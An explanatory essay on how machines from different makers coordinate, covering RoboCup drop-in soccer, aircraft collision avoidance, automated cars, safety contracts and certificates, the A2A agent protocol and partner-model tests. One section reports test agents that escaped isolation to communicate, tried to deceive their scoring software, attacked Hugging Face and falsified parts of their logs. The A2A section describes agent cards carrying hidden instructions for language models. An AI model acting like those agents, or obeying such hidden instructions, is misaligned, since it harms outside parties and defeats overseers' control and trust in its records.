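The robots had the same body, the same rules and a common message format before they met. A robot could tell its teammates where it was, where it had seen the ball and how long ago, where it was walking and which role it intended to play. In 2014 the format was compulsory but nobody checked it, and some robots sent incomplete messages or none. In 2015 the organisers used software that kept a robot off the pitch until its messages contained all the required information, though the software could not check whether that information was true.

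### Goals and judges

Goal difference gives every robot on a side the same credit, so a robot that never left the sideline could share in a win. Over a handful of games, a robot's score also depends heavily on which teammates it happens to get. Organisers of a simulated league found that goal differences settled only after about half of all possible line-ups had played. Physical robots could not play nearly that many games, so Genter and colleagues added human judges.

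In 2014, judges awarded up to 4 points for a useful pass and up to 3 for receiving one, and deducted 2 for pushing a teammate. They could also add or subtract up to 10 points per half for a robot's general participation. They gave no points for goals, which already counted in the goal difference. In 2015, wins, draws and losses replaced goal difference to reduce the effect of lopsided games. The judges' score also counted double that year.

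The correlation between the robots' ranks on the two measures was 0.83 in 2013, 0.36 in 2014 and 0.51 in 2015. Genter and colleagues conclude that the judges were measuring something different from the other measure. Noise could also produce a weak correlation. Each robot was scheduled for only six to eight games. The judges came from the competing teams, were sometimes recruited at short notice, and were often unsure when to award points. Genter and colleagues concede that the scores probably only loosely approximated each robot's ability as a teammate.

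The way the organisers combined the measures also affected the ranking. In 2014 they gave the best robot on each measure 100 points and the worst 0, and placed the others proportionally in between. One robot missed most of its games and received an average judges' score of −15.6, while the others ranged from −8.0 to 4.7. That one low score put nearly all the other robots in the upper half of the scale, which weakened the judges' influence. rUNSWift, the Australian team that won the ordinary tournament that year, had the second-best judges' score but finished ninth. It would have finished fifth if the scale had started at −8.0.

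### What the rankings showed

A team's success with its own robots only weakly predicted its success with unfamiliar teammates in 2014 and 2015, when the correlations between the two rankings were 0.30 and 0.36. The correlation was 0.73 in 2013, but that figure is based on only six teams. All three correlations were positive, and *RoboCup 2D Soccer Simulation League* (2017) cites an earlier study that found the same tendency in three leagues.

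Genter and colleagues infer that good basic skills and ordinary match software are not enough for drop-in games. One of their examples, the Chilean team, came fourth in the 2014 tournament but second to last in the drop-in games. This is weak evidence, because the team failed to field an active robot in some of those games. rUNSWift's case is also ambiguous. It won the ordinary tournament in 2014 and 2015 and came ninth in the drop-in competition both years, but the judges rated it second in 2014 and fifth in 2015. Its low rank came mainly from the results of the sides it was assigned to.

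The top results are more convincing because they repeated. Four German teams (B-Human, HTWK, Nao Devils and Berlin United) finished in the top five in both years. All four had practised in drop-in games at the German Open a few months earlier. Genter and colleagues think this experience helped, but teams that practise more may simply put more work into their robots.

Each year, the five best drop-in players formed an "All Star" side to play the tournament champion. In 2014 they lost only 4–2, to a champion that had conceded one goal in its seven tournament games. In 2015 they lost 5–0, even though four of the five teams represented were the same as the year before. Several players went for the ball at the same time, and none consistently held a position away from it. Genter and colleagues suggest that these robots had become so wary of weak teammates that they could not adjust to good ones.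 A single match cannot confirm this, but it raises the possibility that machines selected for coping with poor partners may work less well with good ones.

### Messages that teammates could not trust

Real robots can be cooperative and still be wrong about where they are, a problem most simulations leave out. A NAO sees only a small part of the field and often misjudges its own position. If it then reports the ball's location, that location will be wrong too, and a teammate that acts on the message walks to the wrong place. Genter and colleagues had expected noisy messages but found that some robots sent consistently incorrect ones.

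Many teams responded by ignoring some or all of the messages they received. Of the 17 teams that described their strategy in 2014, eight did not accept all messages. In 2015, seven of the 19 that described how they used messages ignored them entirely.

B-Human, the team from Laue's university in Bremen, was more selective. Its robot compared its own sightings of the ball with those each teammate reported. If several matched within a certain time, the robot treated that teammate as reliable and took its position and intentions into account. This checks a teammate's honesty and competence during play, but it works only while both robots can see the ball. Genter and colleagues recommend giving doubtful messages less weight instead of discarding them.

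Teams also varied in their willingness to cooperate. The robots attempted very few passes in any of the three years, and five teams in 2015 simply had their robot find the ball and kick it towards the goal. The Taiwanese team NTU RoboPAL finished fifth that year with this strategy and used no messages from teammates, so the competition evidently did not always reward teamwork, despite the judges.

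The organisers had also expected teams to apply published methods for ad hoc teamwork directly, but the methods' assumptions did not hold in practice. For example, an agent that infers partner types would have had to learn about four unfamiliar teammates during one short game, from scarce and unreliable observations.

### Separating a robot's teamwork from its skill

A fast robot with a strong kick can raise its team's score even if it keeps getting in its teammates' way. In *Evaluating Ad Hoc Teamwork Performance in Drop-In Player Challenges*, MacAlpine and Stone (2017) developed a method for separating a robot's teamwork from its individual skill and tested it on simulated NAO robots.

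They first let teams made up entirely of copies of one agent play each other. The average goal difference between two such teams serves as a measure of relative skill. From these results they calculate what each agent should achieve in mixed teams if only skill mattered:

skill(a) = (sum of a's average goal differences against all other agents) / (K × (N − 1))

Here K is the number of players on a side and N is the number of agents in the competition. The teamwork score is whatever remains of the agent's actual result:

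teamwork(a) = average goal difference in drop-in games − skill(a)

To test this, MacAlpine and Stone made ten agents, two at each of five walking speeds. At each speed, one agent left the ball to any teammate that was closer, while the other went for the ball even when a teammate of a different kind was closer. The fastest agent's team beat the four slower ones by 0.24, 0.78, 1.36 and 1.73 goals on average. The researchers counted games between equally fast agents as draws. Each of the four margins counts twice, so the fastest agent's margins against the other nine agents add up to 8.22, and its skill is 8.22 / (5 × 9), or about 0.183.

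Ten agents can form two sides of five in 126 ways, and the researchers played ten games for each. The fastest inconsiderate agent had an average goal difference of 0.109, the third best overall and better than three of the considerate agents. Subtracting its skill of 0.183 left a teamwork score of −0.074. All five considerate agents had positive teamwork scores and all five inconsiderate ones had negative scores, which matched the difference the researchers had built in.

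The method worked less well when the agents' skills were further apart, because it overrated the weak ones. MacAlpine and Stone corrected for this by adding reference agents that differed in speed but had the same teamwork, then fitting a curve through five points to estimate how much of the score came from speed alone. When they applied the method to the ten entries of a 2015 simulated competition, the ranking depended heavily on this curve. HfutEngine3D had the highest uncorrected teamwork score, 0.654, but fell to eighth place with −0.446 after the correction. First place went to the entry from MacAlpine and Stone's own university, an agent that deliberately avoids running into teammates.

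The measure of skill also captures more than skill, because a team of copies may win through private conventions that its members share. Such an agent would seem highly skilled and then receive a low teamwork score. The method therefore measures something close to the gap between self-play and cross-play.

The 2015 analysis had 15 agents, including the reference agents, and 378,378 possible line-ups. The researchers played 1,000 games and predicted the rest with a regression that estimates a strength for each agent and an adjustment for each pair of teammates and each pair of opponents. In two earlier tests with half of the possible line-ups, such predictions reduced the mean squared error by about 50 and 70 percent compared with averaging the games played. For the 27 physical robots of 2015, however, the same model would have had 729 quantities to estimate from 19 games.

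### Robot trials since 2015

Larger humanoid robots began playing drop-in games a little later. *Advanced Soccer Skills and Team Play of RoboCup 2017 TeenSize Winner NimbRo* (2018) describes the games as new to the TeenSize class in 2017, and *NimbRo Robots Winning RoboCup 2018 Humanoid AdultSize Soccer Competitions* (2019) reports that the AdultSize class added them in 2018.

A score can reveal little about teamwork when one participant is much stronger than the rest, as happened in the 2023 AdultSize games. *RoboCup 2023 Humanoid AdultSize Winner NimbRo* (Pavlichenko, Ficht and colleagues, 2024) reports that the robots of NimbRo, a team from the University of Bonn, played four drop-in games alongside robots from other teams, with three robots on each side. Their sides won by a total of 26–0, an average of 6.5 goals a game, and NimbRo's robots scored every goal. In the ordinary tournament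 that followed, NimbRo won its five matches by a total of 40–0, an average of 8. Because the formats differed, the robots from other teams may not have done any harm, but nothing in the results suggests that they helped.

*Leveraging Large Language Model for Heterogeneous Ad Hoc Teamwork Collaboration* (2024) proposes that a robot joining an unknown team should use a language model for its high-level planning, and includes trials on physical robots. Such a trial would count as a meeting of strangers, as in the drop-in games, only if people outside the project programmed the teammates.

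By 2026 football robots had become much better at coordinating within a team. *B-Human '26* (Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues, 2026) describes the first humanoid match with eleven robots on each side. Each B-Human robot works out positions for the whole team, choosing the arrangement that keeps the longest walk as short as possible. It uses the location it last sent to its teammates as its own, even if it now has a better estimate, so that every robot calculates with the same numbers. The robots change formation by majority vote, and a tie goes to the option chosen by the player with the lower number.

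This method is a refined form of locker-room agreement, and it works because all eleven run the same program. A newcomer with different software would calculate different positions, and it might vote for formations that the others don't have.

### How aircraft agree on who climbs

In aviation, such an agreement extends to aircraft from competing makers. Most large passenger aircraft carry TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. Several companies sell the equipment, but a common standard specifies the messages and the logic for choosing what to do, so two aircraft that have never met already share a convention.

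TCAS sends a radio query to nearby aircraft about once a second. The delay before the reply gives the distance, and the reply contains the altitude. The system uses successive replies to estimate how soon the two aircraft will be closest. If they are 6 nautical miles apart and approaching at 720 knots, they have 30 seconds until then. When the remaining time is short and the expected vertical gap is too small, TCAS tells the pilots to climb or descend.

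The two systems have to choose opposite directions. The first to identify the danger chooses one and sends the other system a message ruling out that direction. If the first chooses to pass above, the other can only pass below. The systems repeat these messages throughout the encounter, so one lost transmission rarely matters.

Occasionally, both systems choose the same direction at the same moment. Every aircraft has its own numerical address, and the system with the higher address then reverses its choice. Either aircraft could be the one to reverse, as long as both systems follow the same rule. The addresses give the systems shared labels, which the players of the lever game lacked.

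### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev passenger aircraft and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter approached each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the TCAS collision avoidance systems on the two aircraft directed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS but the Tupolev's followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

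The two TCAS units had coordinated compatible manoeuvres, so the encounter would have passed a test of the machines alone. The failure was in how people and machines worked together. The controller did not know what TCAS had advised, and the rules did not make it clear enough to pilots which instruction took priority. A near miss between two Japanese airliners in January 2001 had already exposed the same conflict between a controller's instructions and TCAS.

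The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body for air travel, afterwards stated explicitly that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise. TCAS could already reverse its advice during an encounter, but only under conditions too narrow for a case like Überlingen, where both aircraft descended at nearly the same height. Engineers changed the logic in version 7.1, which is better at recognising that one aircraft is not complying and can then reverse its advice to the other.

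German investigators could establish the sequence of events because they had recorders from both aircraft and the controller's radio traffic. With records from only one aircraft, they could have determined whether its crew obeyed TCAS, but not why the two aircraft collided.

### New systems among old ones

ACAS X is a newer family of collision avoidance systems. Its designers replaced the hand-written rules of TCAS with tables that a computer calculates in advance to balance preventing collisions against avoiding unnecessary alerts. The family includes ACAS Xa for large crewed aircraft and ACAS Xu for uncrewed aircraft. ACAS Xu can also direct aircraft to turn left or right.

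Airlines replace equipment gradually, so aircraft with the newer collision avoidance system, ACAS X, will encounter aircraft with TCAS II for many years. The two systems may react at different moments and select different manoeuvres. ACAS X must still send coordination messages that TCAS can process, and follow the restrictions it receives in return. RTCA and EUROCAE, the American and European aviation standards bodies, have set interoperability requirements for collision avoidance systems in general. Tests between two copies of ACAS X could not show that it meets these requirements, so its developers also simulated encounters with TCAS.

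Aviation is therefore good evidence that machines from different makers can work together reliably, but only under favourable conditions. The task is narrow, authorities can impose a common rule, and nearly every large aircraft must carry the equipment.

### Automated cars from different companies

Automated cars have no comparable system for deciding which car gives way. They rely mainly on their own sensors and on traffic rules written for human drivers. Those rules leave drivers to work out many situations between themselves, such as when two cars meet in a street too narrow for both.

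A minor collision in Los Angeles in December 2024 is one of the few publicly known encounters of this kind that went wrong. A Waymo robotaxi turning right at about 4 miles an hour hit a Serve Robotics delivery robot that was trying to get from the road onto the pavement. Waymo said that its software had correctly identified the robot as an inanimate object and not a pedestrian. The label was accurate in one sense, but that category also includes boxes and bins, so it poorly describes a machine that reverses and tries again. Serve said that people supervise its robots remotely at crossings, so the encounter was not purely between two machines.

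Official crash data are of limited use for finding more cases. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving systems. The reports list the other party's type, such as car, bus or cyclist, but do not routinely record whether another company's software was driving. An analyst could match two companies' reports by time and place, but would miss encounters in which two cars only blocked each other or braked hard.

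The data also do not include the number of uneventful meetings. Three collisions in a year between cars from two companies would be a serious problem if the cars had met 3,000 times, or once per thousand encounters, but the rate would be one in a million if they had met 3 million times. The companies could estimate the number of meetings from their own recordings, but each has only its own side of an encounter. As at Überlingen, an investigator would need both sets of logs to find out whether a collision came from one car's misjudgment or from two reasonable but incompatible decisions.

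### Agents that coordinated against instructions

Software agents can coordinate well in the field and still do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research.

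Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to deceive the software that scored them. They seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how that software worked. The agents divided up the work, and some ran experiments that could have made them fail their own task but gave the group useful information. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agent that created the board passed its accumulated work to a successor with more resources when its computing budget ran low.

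The incident shows that effective coordination can work against the people responsible for the machines. As with colluding sellers, a score based only on what the agents achieved together would not have measured the harm to outsiders. The agents ran on several models, but all came from one developer, so the incident is not evidence about how machines from different makers work together.

The investigators had far better access than outsiders usually get, and could read about 1,300 complete transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. But some of the activity was missing from their data, and there was so much data that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. In about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. A log is therefore more reliable evidence of how machines behaved together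 if the machines could not alter it.

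## Engineering guarantees and checks during operation

Records of past encounters document failures only after they happen. Engineers can try to rule out particular failures in advance by stating exactly what each machine will do and what it needs from its partner. The machines can then check those conditions while they work.

### Contracts between machines

An assume-guarantee contract is a statement that a system will behave in a specified way if its partner and surroundings meet stated conditions. Two contracts are compatible when each side's guarantee satisfies the other side's assumption.

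Suppose robot A will stay below 1 metre per second in a corridor as long as robot B keeps at least 2 metres away, and B will keep at least 2 metres away as long as A stays below 1.5 metres per second. These two contracts are compatible because a robot that stays below 1 metre per second also stays below 1.5. If A's maker could guarantee only that A would stay below 1.8 metres per second, the contracts would be incompatible, and B could come too close without either robot breaking its contract.

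Although A's behaviour depends on B's and B's on A's, the reasoning is valid if both conditions hold at the start and each robot keeps its guarantee for at least a moment after the other stops keeping its own, because then neither can be the first to stop. But the argument covers only guarantees that something will never happen. For example, if each robot guarantees to send its map once it has received the other's, both can honour their contracts forever without sending anything.

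### The safe-distance rule

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, applies such contracts to traffic. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), working at the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* as part of an answer to what requirements every self-driving car should have to meet. Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that RSS is more about breaking safety down into concrete conditions that can be checked than about how to drive safely.

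One of its rules sets the distance between two cars in the same lane. In the worst case that the rule allows for, the leader brakes as hard as it can, while the follower speeds up for its whole response time and then brakes only as hard as it must. The follower therefore needs a gap of at least

vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of both cars, ρ is the follower's response time, a is its greatest acceleration during that time, b is its weakest braking afterwards, and B is the leader's hardest braking.

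Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The follower responds within 0.5 seconds, may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The leader never brakes harder than 8 m/s². In the worst case, the follower covers 10.25 metres before it brakes, reaches 21 m/s, and covers another 55.1 metres while braking. The leader needs at least 25 metres to stop, so the gap has to be at least 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres.

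If the leader can brake at 10 m/s², it stops within 20 metres and the follower needs a gap of 45.4 metres. A follower only 40.4 metres behind could hit it at about 6.3 m/s (23 km/h), even though the follower had met its own contract. If the leader runs into a wall, it stops almost at once, and the follower needs a gap equal to its full stopping distance of 65.4 metres.

The follower can't learn the leader's braking limit by watching it drive normally, because cars seldom brake as hard as they can. A third car behind the follower has a similar problem. A guarantee that the follower's brakes can deliver at least 4 m/s² is useful for the follower's safety, but the third car also needs to know the hardest the follower will ever brake.

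*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as a set of rules that would prevent all accidents if every car followed them. It also points out that RSS has to distinguish acceptable assertive driving from unacceptable aggressive driving, and that this distinction depends on what a society accepts. The numbers in the formula are therefore partly a convention. If one maker assumes that the car ahead never brakes harder than 8 m/s² and another allows its cars to brake at 10 m/s², both can claim to follow the formula, but their cars may still collide.

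Computers can check the mathematics. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, to prove that cars following the longitudinal rules do not collide. The researchers then translated the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof. This rules out mistakes in the reasoning and in the translation, but not physical faults such as a worn brake pad or a sensor that misjudges distance. The distance rule also covers only one kind of failure, since two cars can keep the required distance and still block each other in a narrow street.

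### Certificates that machines exchange when they meet

With a single fixed contract, a follower must either assume that every leader keeps to the same limit or stay 65.4 metres behind all of them. Conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, let it choose between these options for each leader it meets. Schneider and Trapp worked out how to specify these certificates and turn them into models that machines can evaluate during operation.

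Each certificate lists the safety guarantees a system offers and those it demands from others. As Schneider and colleagues explain, engineers can therefore certify each system at design time, and the systems then check at runtime whether their guarantees and demands match. *ConSerts*, a page by Fraunhofer IESE, the German institute behind the method, explains that this check has to wait until runtime because the systems meet as equals and nobody can fully predict during development which combinations will form.

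The follower's certificate might offer these options at 20 m/s:

| What the leader guarantees | Gap the follower keeps |
|---|---|
| It never brakes harder than 8 m/s² | 40.4 m |
| It never brakes harder than 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Nothing about its braking | 65.4 m |

The maker and the certifying body examine all three cases before the car goes on sale. If the car later meets an unfamiliar leader with a valid certificate for 10 m/s², it uses the 45.4-metre gap. If the radio link fails, it drops back to 65.4 metres, which is safe behind any leader that doesn't reverse.

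Both certificates have to use the same definitions. The leader's maker may have measured 8 m/s² with a full load on a wet road, while the follower's maker used that figure to mean the hardest braking under any conditions. The leader could then brake at 10 m/s² when empty on a dry road, although the figure on its certificate is 8. The automatic check would not detect this failure of grounding because the two numbers match.

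A false certificate can be more dangerous than none. Without a certificate, the follower keeps a distance of 65.4 metres, but it closes to 40.4 metres if it accepts a forged figure of 8 m/s². EMC2's *WP6*, slides from a research project on embedded systems, accordingly mentions work on security alongside runtime safety checks.

To rely on a certificate, the follower needs a digital signature, which shows that the holder of a certain key issued the certificate and that nobody has altered it since. A separate identity check must connect that key to a particular company or testing body. The certified braking figure may still be wrong, because a maker can sign a mistake or a lie, so someone independent has to test the brakes. The test also has to apply to the software running now. If an update raises the car's hardest braking to 10 m/s², an earlier certificate is out of date. One remedy is a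 tamper-resistant chip that reports a digital fingerprint of the loaded software, which the follower can compare with the fingerprint in the test report.

### What agent protocols declare

Software agents have also begun to exchange declarations, though with much weaker guarantees. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard that lets agents from different makers find each other and delegate work. Google launched it in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support it. Huawei uses it to connect its assistant Celia with agents inside apps, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026).

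The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires every agent that accepts work to publish an agent card. The card lists the agent's provider, address, login requirements, accepted formats and skills. The specification's sample card, for an invented route planner that offers "optimal" routes, includes a version number but has no field for test results or past conduct.

Signing the card is optional, but the specification recommends that clients verify at least one signature before trusting a card. The Agentic AI Foundation describes signed cards as a way to verify identity, but Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that a signature protects the card from alteration and doesn't show whether the organisation behind the key deserves trust. A signature can include the web address of the key used to check it, so a forger could sign a fake card and direct clients to the forger's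 own key. Clients can avoid this only by checking independently which keys belong to which company.

Ghumare also describes two attacks that the security company Palo Alto Networks identified. In one, a fake card copies a trusted card and changes only the address where clients send their work. In the other, the card's descriptions contain hidden instructions for the language model that reads them. A valid signature does not stop the second attack if the attacker signed the card.

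The protocol handles version mismatches well. Each client states its A2A version in every request, and an agent that doesn't support that version returns an error. Ghumare notes that a missing version number counts as version 0.3, so an old client that omits it immediately gets an error from an agent limited to version 1.0. The two copies of grok-3 that mixed up rows and columns had no such warning. However, the check covers only the protocol. If a provider replaced the language model behind an agent, the agent's messages would still have the correct format.

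### Exchanging messages and working together

Conformance tests show that agents can exchange messages. The A2A Project's *A2A Protocol Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK)* for A2A 0.3.0 tests whether an agent follows the specification. It separates mandatory from optional requirements and selects tests based on the declarations in the agent's card. The A2A Project's *ITK* sends a nested instruction through a chain of agents built with different software kits and checks that the instruction gets through using several kinds of connection.

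A pass rules out a large class of failures that would otherwise take custom code for every pair of makers to prevent, but it does not show that the agents can work together. The maze-solving models and the programming agents could all read each other's messages, yet many of their joint tasks failed because agents misread coordinates or did not do what they had promised.

A2A leaves much of this problem to its users. As Ghumare points out, a skill on a card is only a name with tags and examples, and has no agreed meaning. A request for an "optimal" route may return the cheapest one when the fastest was needed. The status "completed" means only that the other agent has marked the task as finished. The protocol is designed to let agents keep their plans, memory and tools private, so the client usually can't inspect how the work was done and has to check the result instead.

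Other standards are still being developed. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many internet standards, has received a draft for agent cards that reveal only the capabilities relevant to a particular job and prove the agent's identity cryptographically. Anyone may submit such a draft, so this one may never become a standard. Google Cloud and PayPal are extending A2A with a protocol that authorises payments between shopping and merchant agents. Both cover important parts of a transaction, but neither provides a test of how well two agents cooperate.

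### Statistical guarantees from recorded encounters

Nobody can write a complete contract for a partner whose program is secret, but recordings of its behaviour may support a statistical guarantee. Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues (2025), in *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, developed a method for this. The user supplies recordings of earlier encounters, a set of candidate policies for the ego agent, a list of possible partner types, and a requirement. The method returns the candidate with the highest estimated reward among those that satisfy

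Pr(g(P) ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

g(P) is the average amount by which policy P exceeds the requirement, and δ is the risk of error the user accepts. With δ at 0.05, at most 5 percent of the data sets the user might have collected would lead the method to approve a policy that fails the requirement. If no candidate passes, the method returns "No solution".

The guarantee concerns an average over encounters, so g does not have to be positive in every one. A policy could meet a limit on the average number of collisions and still have a serious collision once a month. A contract is better suited to a rule that must hold every time, such as the safe distance.

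The method uses recordings of an old policy to estimate how a new one would have performed, so it gives more weight to episodes that the new policy would have made more likely. Suppose the old policy waited at a junction with probability 0.5 and the new one would wait with probability 0.75. An episode in which the robot waited then counts 1.5 times. These weights multiply across choices, so an episode with 25 such choices would count about 25,000 times. A few episodes can therefore dominate the estimate.

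Zorzi and colleagues reduce this noise with a model of the task and the partners. They use one part of the data to estimate how the task responds to each action and which type each partner most resembles, and the rest to evaluate the candidates. Because they know the old policy exactly, a wrong guess about a partner's type makes the estimates noisier but does not bias them. In agents that choose their actions by Bayesian inference over partner types, a wrong guess can lead directly to the wrong action.

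Finally, the method subtracts a safety margin from each estimate and approves only the policies that still meet the requirement. The margin has to be larger when there are several candidates, since one of them might pass by luck. With four candidates and δ at 0.05, the method allows each an error risk of 0.0125. Zorzi and colleagues calculated the margin in two ways, with an extended version of Bernstein's inequality, which is valid for data sets of any size, and with Student's t, which needs less data but assumes that the average estimate follows a bell curve. That assumption is only approximately true in small samples.

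The method was tested on three tasks, including Chain World, in which three agents advance along a chain of positions only if they all choose the same action. The requirement there was a minimum level of agreement. With δ at 0.15, the method never selected a policy that failed the requirement, even with small data sets. A simpler method, which chose the policy with the highest estimated reward, selected a failing one 10 to 25 percent of the time. With 20 recorded episodes, the version using Student's t found an acceptable policy in about a quarter of the trials and returned no policy in the rest.

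In the second task, a version of blackjack, two players have to agree on whether to draw. The third, level-based foraging, required a minimum average reward. Both tasks used a δ of 0.05, and in both the method needed about 5,000 episodes before it regularly returned a policy. It made mistakes only in blackjack, and rarely, when it used Student's t with very little data. In foraging, it found a policy in about 75 percent of the trials with 10,000 episodes. But with 5,000 or more episodes, the simpler method no longer chose failing policies in that task either, so the guarantee made little practical difference once there was enough data to obtain it.

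The foraging test ran 30 trials for each data set size. Even if none had produced a mistake, the true error rate could still be nearly 10 percent. The main support for the 5 percent limit is therefore mathematical, and only Bernstein's inequality provides that support for data sets of limited size.

The partner must also behave the same way after the recordings as during them, and its choices in a given situation must not depend on which policy the ego agent follows. This excludes partners that learn, remember how they were treated, or receive an update. The ego agent also needs thousands of recorded encounters. At one minute each, 5,000 encounters take about 83 hours. The method is therefore better suited to improving an existing partnership than to a first meeting, unless the owner already has recordings of the same kind of partner from another site.

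### Trials and monitors

Machines that have not worked together before can start with tasks where failure does little damage. Two robots that will eventually carry glass panels could first carry empty crates. If 30 trips go well, their failure rate on such trips is probably below 10 percent, and they can move on to loads of modest value. The trips should include the situations most likely to expose a mismatch, such as a narrow doorway or a lost message.

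A low-stakes trial with crates may not reveal problems with carrying glass panels, which may bend and swing in ways that crates don't. A partner that would gain by refusing only when the load is heavy will appear willing when the crates are empty. If the partner is unforgiving, like those in Loftin and Oliehoek's first example, a wrong move in the trial may damage later cooperation.

A runtime monitor checks during operation whether stated conditions still hold. The follower's monitor could measure how hard the leader brakes and raise an alarm if the braking exceeds 8 m/s². By then the gap is too small for the guarantee to hold. With a gap of 40.4 metres and a leader braking at 10 m/s², the follower can still avoid a collision by braking at 4.4 m/s² instead of 4, so the alarm is useful only to a car that can brake harder than 4 m/s².

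Monitors are more useful when they warn earlier. They can detect a wet road, an expired certificate, delayed messages or a change in the partner's software version, all of which may weaken an assumption before anything dangerous happens. *Slow Down, Move Over* derived its monitors directly from the formal model and used them to check whether simulated cars behaved as the model assumed. If a car's motion departs from the model, the proof no longer applies to that car.

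### Testing a model of the partner

Some assumptions concern the partner's decisions, which no sensor can measure directly. Bayesian inference over a list of partner types cannot show whether any type on the list is right, as *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) notes. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) gives a test, first published in 2015, that checks a single model of the partner without comparing it to other models.

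They begin with five rounds of an interaction in which the partner chooses among three actions. Before each round, the agent's model gives a probability for each action:

| Round | Predicted probabilities of actions 1, 2 and 3 | Partner's action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 3 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.0, 0.4, 0.6 | 3 | 1.00 |
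| 5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 2 | 0.50 |

*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) notes that the agent can't reject its model of the partner outright, because every action the partner took was possible under that model. Counting how often the partner chose each action doesn't help much either, because the model's predictions change from round to round.

The last column shows one of the scores that Albrecht and Ramamoorthy use, the probability of the chosen action divided by that of the most likely action. The partner averages 0.47. A partner that followed the model would average 0.81 over these rounds, and would score 0.47 or less only about three times in a thousand. At their threshold of 0.01, this simple version of the test rejects the model after five rounds.

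The full method can combine several scores. It repeatedly simulates a partner that follows the model to estimate how much the scores normally vary. It then checks whether the real partner's result is unusual. Each step took less than 10 milliseconds on an ordinary computer, which is fast enough for many robots.

The method was tested in 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 steps each, with partners that chose actions at random according to changing probabilities. Its accuracy was often close to 100 percent. The main exception was a score based only on action frequencies, which usually failed to reject wrong models because different partners' frequencies became similar in the long run.

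The method had more trouble with partners that reacted to the agent's moves. In 78 small games, it seldom rejected a correct model, but it caught wrong ones only some of the time. The agent might never take the action that would expose the error. For example, a robot that wrongly believes its partner always gives way will never find out if it stops at every doorway itself. When Albrecht and Ramamoorthy had the agent choose its actions at random, the test detected many more wrong models, though it still missed a good number when the partners were neural networks. A robot at work can't behave at random for long, but it can occasionally test its assumptions when a mistake would do little harm.

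The threshold determines how many false alarms a test gives and how long it takes to detect a real change. Suppose a robot predicts that its partner will go left at 90 percent of junctions and right at 10 percent. It checks the partner's choices in blocks of 20 junctions and raises an alarm if a block contains too many right turns. The table gives average numbers of junctions, assuming the choices are independent and any change starts at the beginning of a block.

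| Alarm if the partner goes right at least | Junctions between false alarms | Delay if the partner now goes right 20% of the time | Delay if it now goes right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times in 20 | 460 | 54 | 20 |
| 6 times in 20 | 1,800 | 102 | 20 |
| 7 times in 20 | 8,400 | 231 | 21 |

All three thresholds detect the large change almost immediately. For the small change, raising the threshold from 5 to 7 makes false alarms 18 times rarer but detection about four times slower. The right choice depends on what an alarm triggers. Frequent false alarms are acceptable if the robot only slows down a little, but not if it abandons the job.

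Larger teams produce more false alarms. A team of ten robots that all watch one another has 90 observations to test in each block. With the middle threshold and independent alarms, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given block is 64 percent, so a team that stopped at every alarm would spend much of its time standing still.

### When both machines fall back

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest that when an agent rejects its model, it should form a new one or switch to a default plan, such as a maximin strategy, which makes the worst possible result as good as it can be. For the following car, a cautious default is to keep the 65.4-metre gap.

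A default that protects one machine can be harmful when both use it. At the steep ramp, a robot that helps may get nothing, while one that refuses gets at least 5 points, so the maximin strategy is to refuse. Suppose a false alarm makes one robot refuse. Its partner sees this unexpected behaviour, rejects its model of the first robot as helpful, and refuses too. Neither then gets any further evidence that the other would help, so a single false alarm could leave each of them with 5 points instead of 8 in every later encounter.

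Two robots that meet in a corridor can block each other indefinitely. If both wait for the other to pass, neither moves, and if both back away for five seconds and try again, they meet in the middle every time. A common remedy is for each robot to wait a random time. With ten equally likely waiting times, two robots choose the same one in a tenth of their attempts, and three times in a row with a chance of one in a thousand. Robots with unique numbers can instead use a fixed rule about who goes first, as aircraft do when their collision avoidance systems choose the same direction.

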